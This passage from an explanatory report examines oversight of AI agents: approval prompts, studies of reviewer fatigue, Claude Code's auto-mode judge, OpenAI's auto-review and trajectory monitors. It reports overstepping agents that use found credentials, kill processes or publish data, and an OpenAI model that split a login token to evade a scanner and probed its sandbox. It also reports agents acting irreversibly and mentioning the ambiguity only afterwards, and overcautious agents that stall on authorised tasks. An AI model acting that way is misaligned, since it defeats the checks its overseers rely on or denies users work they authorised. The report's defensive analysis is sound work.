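Some brokers didn't follow the rule. Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The SEC found that this review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. Examiners at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, have also found firms with no pre-trade order limits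 or preset capital thresholds for some trading venues, according to FINRA's *Market Access*.

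## Asking a person before the action runs

A broker's software can check an order against a dollar limit, but a harness can't use a preset limit to determine whether `old-exports` holds anything the company needs. For questions like that, an operator can have the harness pause and ask someone. A correct refusal prevents the harm completely, but people approve most of the actions they are shown, including ones they should refuse.

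### One prompt, start to finish

In the storage example, an approval goes like this.

1. A rule matches the call. The harness holds `delete_volume old-exports` because the operator requires approval for deletions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems with prompts of this kind. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most of them ask about single commands or calls.
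2. The harness prepares the request. AWS advises storing the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences before notifying anyone, so that the reviewer can open them on the screen where they decide.
3. The person chooses. The basic options are to allow the call or deny it. Many tools also offer to allow similar calls for the rest of the session, and some let the reviewer change the call's parameters.
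4. If the person approves, the harness runs the call.
5. If the person refuses, the harness tells the model, and the task continues. Agents then look for another path by design, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The storage agent might next ask to delete the files on the volume, and the person would have to recognise the same effect in a different command.
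6. If nobody answers before the timeout, the request goes to a second reviewer or the operator's default answer applies.
7. The harness records who answered, when the request went out and when the answer came back.

### What a command leaves out

At step 3 the person often has little more than the command to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. In one case the agent asked to run `python3 setup.py`. That command looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script, so the user was approving code the prompt didn't show.

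A readable command can have the same problem, since `delete_volume old-exports` doesn't show that the volume contains invoices. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable. A better prompt might read "Permanently delete `old-exports`: contains 9,000 scanned invoices, no backup found". The harness would have to inspect the volume and look for a backup before showing this prompt.

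More detail doesn't always help a reviewer catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. People who read its long list of steps, with summaries in between, still missed small errors that had large effects. In a long record, a reviewer can easily overlook the one fact that would change the decision.

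### How people use the prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

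The 97% figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who catches every danger still approves 99.9% of all prompts, and a user who approves without reading approves 100%. To tell careful users from careless ones, someone has to show them prompts known to be dangerous and count how many they refuse.

Anthropic tested how people respond to a dangerous permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

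Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. Testers who met it early in a session refused about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. (The automated check that Anthropic was promoting blocked 89% of the same commands.)

The earlier cost rule assumed that the reviewer missed one wrong deletion in five. For the volume with an untested backup, each review was then worth $41.44 and cost about $3. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of wrong deletions, a review is worth about $7, and at 5% it is worth $2.59, which is less than it costs. With no backup, a review is worth $25 even at the 5% rate, so it is still worth doing, but 19 in 20 wrong deletions would get through.

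### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic published the result in an announcement that automated checks would replace most prompts by default, so it had a commercial interest in human reviewers doing badly. The announcement doesn't describe the commands in enough detail for an outsider to judge how obvious the danger was.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more closely, and some testers may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But people who know that someone is evaluating them often take more care than usual, and the study can't show which effect was larger. Many real users turn prompts off, which suggests that having something to lose doesn't reliably make people read them.

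The fall in the share of dangerous commands caught, from 17% to 5%, is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because each tester saw one dangerous command and the two rates therefore come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue within a session also can't explain the main result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had the habit of clicking through prompts, failed to recognise the danger, or not cared what happened to a test machine.

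### What independent studies found

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a better result from people with less technical knowledge. In an online simulation, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

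One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model had not already let through. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decided when to ask | Prompts per person | Approval rate for unrequested actions, when asked | Unrequested actions blocked |
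|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action needed approval | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

People who saw every prompt blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Not every approval of an unrequested action was a mistake. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. But 12 of the 34 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

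Two differences probably explain much of the gap between Yan's 60% and Anthropic's 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved scrutiny, so participants were often reminded that refusing was sometimes right. Real agents rarely propose that many bad actions, so Yan's figure is optimistic for everyday use. The task also involved no real accounts, so Yan's participants, like Anthropic's testers, had nothing of their own to lose.

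Outside the laboratory, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Declining scrutiny could explain this, but the reviewers may also have received better code or learned which problems mattered. Code review is also slower and more deliberate than answering an approval prompt, so the results may not apply to such prompts.

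Careful review of code doesn't seem to carry over to approving an agent's actions. In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident had 2.76 times the odds of approving actions this way, even after adjustment for how much they used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show cause, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will fix the problem.

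*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers two reasons why even diligent people may approve an agent's actions too readily. The person answering the prompts is usually trying to finish the task, and each refusal delays it. They also see the agent's proposal before forming their own view, which makes them more likely to agree.

### Asking less often

In a response to a US government consultation, Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues for this theoretically, on the basis that each prompt uses up some of a reviewer's limited attention. Turan's results come from a model of a tiring reviewer, not from observations of people.

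Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of how much asking less often could help. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a session, one of them dangerous, and a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the harness asks about every action and the dangerous one is equally likely to be anywhere, the reviewer has an 11% chance of catching it. If the harness asks about only ten actions and the dangerous one is among them, the chance is 17%. To do as well as asking about everything, the harness must include the dangerous action in those ten at least 65% of the time. Even if it always does, the reviewer will miss about five dangerous actions in six, unless rarer prompts make people read more carefully than Anthropic's testers did early in a session.

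Letting users choose when to be asked worked badly in Yan's study. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Part of this is selection, since people who chose "never" saw no prompts for those actions. But the group also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Having written the rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. (Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.)

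### A second approver and more time

An operator can require two approvals for the most serious actions. If two people each miss 20% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. If each misses 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did, together they still miss about 75%. A second approver therefore helps most when the first is already fairly good.

Two approvers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both read the same uninformative prompt, or if the second knows that the first has approved. The operator can hide the first answer from the second approver, and can choose a second approver who isn't waiting for the task to finish. For example, it would be reasonable to ask both the employee who wants a tidy account and the person responsible for the company's records to approve the deletion of `old-exports`.

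More time could also help. The people in Yan's study who answered all 18 prompts spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each, which is enough time to read a sentence but not to look for a backup.

However, more time helps only a reviewer who knows what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes wrong in ways that caused no visible failure. They often missed these defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some found evidence of it but misread it. A longer deadline should therefore come with a specific task, such as opening three files from the volume before approving its deletion.

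### Approving the plan instead of each action

Anthropic's 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with plans than with permission prompts. It doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because a user may reject a safe plan that solves the wrong problem. To compare how well people detect danger in plans and prompts, an experimenter would have to put the same dangerous step in both, but Anthropic's experiment used only prompts.

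A plan and a prompt give the reviewer different information, which matters most when events don't follow the plan.

| What happens | One approval of the plan | Approval of each action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the six volumes it listed | One decision, with the whole task in view | Six prompts, each about one volume |
| The agent will copy server logs into a team chat | The reviewer can see where the logs will end up | Each prompt may look harmless |
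| A colleague starts using `old-exports` after the approval | The approval is out of date, and the deletion still runs | A prompt just before the deletion can show the change |
| A step fails, and the agent tries something new | The approval doesn't cover the new action, but the harness has to notice | The new action gets its own prompt |

The two can work together. The person approves a list of exact calls, the harness runs those calls without further prompts, and any other call that changes something goes back to the person. Prompts then become rare, and each deserves attention because the agent is about to do something it didn't plan. At PocketOS, a plan for fixing a credential mismatch in staging would be very unlikely to include deleting a storage volume, so the deletion would have waited for approval, provided that the harness recognised the request as a deletion.

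Approving a plan in advance works only if the plan is specific. "Delete unused volumes" would cover `old-exports` and any other volume the agent believed to be unused. The harness also has to check just before each call that the facts behind the approval still hold. In a task such as debugging, where the agent can't predict its later steps, most calls would fall outside the plan, and a person would again have to approve them one by one.

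### Agents that stop of their own accord

An agent could also recognise that it lacks something it needs and ask before anyone has to catch a mistake. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this informed abstention and argue that current benchmarks discourage it. An agent that guesses a missing record number correctly gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none.

They distinguish three gaps that should make an agent pause:

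- **Specification.** The request leaves out something the action requires. If a manager says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent should ask which Sarah, how much and why.
- **Verification.** The agent can't confirm a fact it is relying on. It should make one limited check, then hand over to a person if that doesn't settle the matter.
- **Authority.** The next step makes a binding commitment or a major change that nobody has explicitly approved. The agent should prepare everything, state exactly what it will do, and wait. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this a commitment pause.

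They tested the idea on seven models in 144 simulated personnel and server-management scenarios. In 120 hazardous scenarios the agent lacked something it needed, and in the other 24 it had full authorisation. They compared agents with no policy, agents with a written instruction to pause, and agents whose harness checked for the three gaps before each tool call. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous scenarios in which something stopped the action, and the second is the share of authorised scenarios that the agent completed.

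| Model | No policy | Written instruction | Check in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The harness check did better, blocking between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions across the seven models and letting through 75% to 92% of authorised tasks. But in that condition software outside the agent decides when to stop, so the result is stronger evidence for enforced pauses than for trusting an agent's own judgment. With only 24 authorised scenarios, each one changes the percentage of authorised tasks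 let through by about four points.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested whether agents notice a reason to stop. In one task, a user asks an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, but two reservations match that name. The cancellation is permanent, so the agent should ask which one the user means.

Whether agents went ahead depended heavily on how the search tool presented the second reservation. Across 36 older models and 16 tasks of this type, agents went ahead in 20% of runs when the tool listed both records, and in 54% when it showed one record and a count of two. Three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, never went ahead in either case. But when the tool returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs.

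Some agents mentioned the ambiguity too late. Qwen3.5-27B acted in about half of its runs with the count, and in 63% of those it mentioned the other match in its closing message, after the irreversible action had gone through. This figure is for one model and isn't a general rate, but it shows that an agent can have the relevant fact and use it only in its report. When Zhao and colleagues made the action reversible, so that telling the user afterwards would have been acceptable, 11 of the 12 models that acted on the count told the user in at most half of those runs.

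When a written instruction told the older models to ask if more than one record matched, their rate of acting on the count fell from 54% to 9%. But as with GPT-4o, the instruction also made many models unlikely to act even when only one record matched. With it, 16 of the 36 models acted in no more than a quarter of those runs.

A human approver would have the same difficulty as the agent. If the search returns only one Sophia Silva, the approval prompt will show only her, and a careful person has no reason to refuse. Zhao and colleagues therefore also changed the lookup tool. In a customer-service test where two customers shared a name and postcode, the original lookup returned the wrong customer first, which led older models to change the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The replacement returned no account until the user supplied a matching street address. When the user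 was truthful and knew the address, the agent could not change the wrong account, and agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that tidies a company's cloud storage.

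The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations, monitor the system in operation and follow its performance after it goes on the market. For most systems, the article doesn't list the fields a log must contain. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to keep its logs for at least six months and to assign competent people to oversee it.

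The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

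Neither article requires a person to approve each action before it runs. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and the companies that build and use the system decide whether that means approval in advance. One could argue that oversight of an irreversible action is effective only if it comes first. The closest thing to a general approval rule covers only remote biometric identification. When a system identifies someone, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

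A company could meet the logging requirement and still not know whether its oversight works. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't show how people delegated and supervised the work. If 910 testers approve a dangerous command and hardly any of them read the prompt, an ordinary log records their approvals but not whether they read it. Recording how long each person took and what they opened before approving would give an investigator more evidence.

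These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

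## Models that judge each action before it runs

An operator can also have a second model approve or reject each proposed call before the harness runs it. A well-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, which launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). It has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since 14 August, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

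### From a tool call to a verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, and Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, describes the design as of November 2026. Suppose the storage agent runs in auto mode. The employee has asked it to delete whatever is unused, and the model proposes `delete_volume old-exports`.

1. **Fixed rules.** The harness compares the call with rules that the user or the organisation has written. A "deny" rule blocks the call, an "ask" rule brings up a prompt, and an "allow" rule usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because the judge would otherwise never see the riskiest commands.
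2. **Exemptions.** Calls that only read generally go ahead without the judge. So do edits to files in the project folder, apart from some protected ones. The user can review those edits in version control, and routine coding would be slow if every edit had to wait for a verdict.
3. **A fast filter.** Almost everything else goes to the judge, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. Its first stage gives a one-word answer, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs.
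4. **A slower second stage.** If the first stage flags the call, the judge gets the same input again, with an instruction to reason carefully before answering. The harness blocks the call only if this stage also decides against it.

The deletion matches no rule or exemption, so it reaches the judge. By default, the judge should block the agent from deleting a stored resource that it didn't create in the session and the user didn't name. "Delete whatever is unused" doesn't name `old-exports`. Anthropic applies the same principle to code. A user who says "clean up the repo" hasn't authorised a force-push, which overwrites a shared project's history, but a user who says "force-push this branch" has.

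If the employee then writes "yes, delete `old-exports`", the judge should let the deletion through, because explicit consent overrides most of the block rules. The exceptions, called hard denials, cover only sending data out by default. So the invoices could still be lost if neither the employee nor the judge knows that they are on the volume. For most destructive actions, the judge decides whether the user asked for the action, not whether anyone can undo it.

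### What the judge sees

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own explanations, because the agent might write a persuasive but wrong justification, such as that the user had implicitly approved the deletion earlier. It also removes the results that tools return. Hostile instructions usually enter through those results, for example in a web page that tells the agent to upload passwords, and they can't mislead a judge that never receives them. (A separate check scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack.)

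In Anthropic's tests of other arrangements, the judge did worse on a set of dangerous actions when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

However, the judge can't check many facts. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never mentioned that job, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. The text of a command also doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

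Anthropic has since given the judge some facts that the harness collects. When a command would discard uncommitted work, the harness first checks whether any exists and passes the result to the judge. Ordinary code produces this information, so the agent can't insert arguments into it.

An agent can also delegate work to other agents, which treat its instructions as if they came from a user. The judge therefore reviews a task before the agent hands it over, while the judge can still compare it with the person's request. The judge also reviews the finished work, but by then it can only attach a warning.

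### What happens after a block

The harness sends the model the judge's reason for blocking the call, with an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. A false block therefore usually adds one retry, and the task continues. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. If the judge returns no usable answer, the harness denies the call.

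In March, a session with no user present ended when it reached either limit. By November, such a session continued, though the blocked action still didn't go ahead. The limits are now a weaker safeguard for unattended agents, whose repeated attempts are the least likely to be noticed.

### Why the second stage misses more

Anthropic published these results for the March version:

| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
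|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user would approve, such as using a credential it happened to find.

The second stage sees only the calls that the first stage has flagged. It can release some of them, but it can't catch anything that the first stage let through. If m₁ is the first stage's miss rate and s is the share of flagged dangerous actions that the second stage releases, the total miss rate is

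m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)s.

For the overeager actions, s is about 11%. The second stage released about 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had flagged, so it distinguished harmless calls from overeager ones fairly well, although every dangerous action it releases is an extra miss.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as consent. For instance, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

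### How uncertain the 17% is

A miss rate of 17% among 52 actions means about nine misses. The standard error is

√(0.173 × 0.827 / 52) ≈ 0.052,

or about five percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a rough 95% interval of 7% to 28%. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, runs from 9% to 30%. The true miss rate for actions like these could therefore be about half the published figure or nearly double it.

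The interval accounts only for chance. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a judge to catch.

The 6.6% figure is odd because it would mean 3.4 misses out of 52. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't explain the figure in its account.

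### What the rates mean for 100,000 calls

Suppose the judge reviews 100,000 calls, of which 100 are dangerous. (The number of dangerous calls is invented.) The March rates would give these results:

| Check | Dangerous calls that run | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| First stage only | About 7 | About 8,500 |
| Both stages | 17 | About 400 |

With both stages, the judge blocks 83 dangerous calls and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five in six blocks are mistakes. The false-block rate is only 0.4%, but there are 999 harmless calls for every dangerous one. Because the miss rate is uncertain, between 9 and 30 dangerous calls could plausibly run.

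The second stage prevents about 780 false blocks for each extra dangerous call it lets through. If a false block costs 50 cents in time and computing, the second stage is worth using only when a dangerous call costs less than about $390 on average. Most coding mistakes may cost less than that, but deleting a $500,000 volume with no backup costs far more. An operator that builds its own judge could use both stages for ordinary calls but, when the first stage flags a deletion without a tested backup, send it to a person instead of the second stage.

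A count of blocks includes false ones, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions a judge catches. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But false blocks alone could explain that figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 judged calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block.

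Each retry gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. If an agent tried to achieve the same dangerous effect in three ways, and each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that detects the danger once will often detect it again, but the calculation still shows why the instruction not to work around a block matters.

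### The August comparison with human reviewers

In the study where paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands (937 of 1,053). Anthropic also found that auto mode's block rate didn't fall as sessions got longer.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. This implies that 110 commands got past both. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only about 5% of those it missed, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding one of these testers as a second check would have raised the share caught by only about half a percentage point.

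This part of the study measures only how many dangerous commands the judge missed, so a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic also describes the commands as clearly dangerous, so the result doesn't show how auto mode handles ambiguous ones.

Anthropic also describes cases inside the company where a block appears to have prevented real harm. In one, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

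### Why flagged sessions are not a random sample

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

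These figures are shares of flagged sessions, and most sessions were never flagged, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. The comparison could also be misleading if the safety systems flagged manual and auto mode sessions for different reasons. Suppose each approval method had 100,000 sessions, including 63 with serious harm, and the systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, the harmful share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked calls looked suspicious, the share would be 2.4%, and auto mode would look much safer even though both methods had led to equal harm.

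Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, or what share of all sessions that was. Auto mode was also optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different tasks or habits. The bias could make auto mode look either safer or less safe than it is, and auto mode may in fact be safer. To find out, someone would have to assign users to the two modes at random and grade a random sample of their sessions.

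### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks while making the changes, but the judge also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

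Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to run 72 scenarios ten times each. Each scenario contained hidden instructions for an agent to do something harmful, such as leak data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. However, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so this result is little evidence of how well the judge works.

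In the same tests, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access and no reviewer. That dropped to 5.83% in Codex's auto-review mode, which uses a judge made by OpenAI, although some of the improvement may come from other restrictions in that mode.

### OpenAI's auto-review

Auto-review judges only the actions that need to go beyond Codex's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three.

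The judge correctly refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. That miss rate is lower than auto mode's 17%, but the two companies tested different cases, and OpenAI's were synthetic. OpenAI also reports that the judge approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. If every user was right to approve, the false-block rate would be 0.9%. But people often approve dangerous actions, so some of the judge's refusals may have been correct.

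Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead the judge. They add that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, or cause harm inside the sandbox, which auto-review doesn't cover.

### A stress test with an 81% miss rate

Auto mode did much worse in the first independent evaluation, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026). In April, Ji, Li and colleagues gave Claude Code 128 prompts for server-management work, such as cancelling jobs or restarting services. The user's aim was always clear, but the prompts did not always specify exactly which targets the agent should act on, how many, or how risky the work was. In one group of tasks, the agent could cancel `job-dev-4812-a` but had to leave the similarly named `job-dev-4812-s` alone.

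The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and 115 of the 142 ran, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The published rates imply this breakdown:

| Actions | Judge blocked | Judge allowed | Ran without reaching the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised (142) | 27 | 64 | 51 |
| Authorised (111) | 22 | 47 | 42 |

More than a third of the actions fell under an exemption and were never sent to the judge. This explains only about 11 points of the difference from Anthropic's 17%, because the judge also missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it did check.

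Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions were conspicuous enough for a person or a later review to notice. Ji and colleagues built their tasks around doubtful authorisation, which was also involved in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. Many of the questions these tasks raised were hard to answer from the judge's input. For example, only a tool result may show that a job belongs to someone else, and the harness removes tool results. Ji and colleagues found that the judge was more likely to flag a broad operation than a precisely targeted one, even when the precise one had the wrong target.

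The judge also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it saw, so it wasn't simply too lenient. Repeated attempts at the same restart inflate that figure. On tasks involving production systems, it blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, compared with 9.2% on lower-risk tasks, yet it still missed 74.7% of the unauthorised ones. A stricter judge would therefore have blocked more authorised actions without solving the main problem, which was that it lacked the information to tell the right target from the wrong one.

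The two studies also counted different actions. Ji and colleagues counted any action outside the authorised targets, even if it cancelled only a minor test job, while Anthropic's set contained only actions it considered dangerous. The stress test used one agent model, artificial systems and one run per prompt. Another Claude model labelled the actions, but a human check of 50 labels found only six disagreements, and changing all six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

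Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate and shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic. But an organisation whose staff give vague instructions about shared systems should expect more misses than Anthropic found. It can reduce them by having staff name exact targets and by writing fixed rules for resources that no agent should touch.

For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions. Its testers were poor reviewers, but a person who knows which jobs belong to whom has information that the judging model lacks.

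### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Even a judge with accurate facts about each action can miss a harmful sequence of actions, like the one that copied a secret key from server logs into a team chat. *SafetyDrift* (2026) calls this safety drift and gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing passwords and then sends an email.

Auto mode covers this only partly. Its judge receives many of the agent's earlier tool calls, but by November the harness was leaving out simple reads as well as all tool results. The judge might recognise a password quoted in the email, but it has no way to trace a paraphrase of something confidential back to the document.

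Agents can also produce such sequences deliberately. OpenAI describes a long-running model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem from the server that graded them. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained a login token. The model then disguised the token in separate pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. It said in its comments and its reasoning that this was to get past the scanner. A check that looked for a complete token in each action would have found nothing, but anyone reading the steps in order could have seen their purpose.

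### A monitor that pauses the session

After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops. As described in July 2026, the process works like this:

1. The monitor looks for signs that the agent is getting around a limit set by the user or a safety boundary.
2. If it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user.
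3. The user inspects the session and decides whether the alert is justified.
4. If it was a false alarm, the user can let the agent continue.

This monitor can stop an agent partway through a task, unlike OpenAI's, which reviews finished sessions. The user can also see the earlier steps in sequence, which is more informative than a prompt about a single command.

The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour when OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents with them in place. OpenAI gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't always repeat its original actions in the replays. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity, including a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, but an operator worried about irreversible actions should probably grade such a command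 by what it could have done.

OpenAI doesn't say whether each action waits for the monitor's verdict. If actions don't wait, an agent that takes a step every five seconds will take four more during a 20-second review. Pausing the agent may not stop a command already running, as happened with Joshi's interrupted command.

A pause also can't undo steps that have already passed their commit point. If the monitor detects a leak only when the agent sends the email, pausing can prevent a second email, but the recipients will still have the first.

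The monitor is most useful when a harmful action has a long lead-up. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox before it opened pull request 287. Pausing it during that hour would have kept its method private, but a pause just after the pull request opened could only have helped OpenAI close it sooner. If an agent deletes a database in its first risky call, there is no lead-up for the monitor to read, so the operator has to stop the call before it runs or make sure the call's effects are reversible.

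## Running actions provisionally, with commit and rollback

An operator can make many effects reversible by having the harness run the action on a disposable copy. The harness compares the copy before and after the action, and a reviewer then decides whether to keep the result (commit it) or discard it (roll it back). The reviewer can see what the action did instead of having to predict it.

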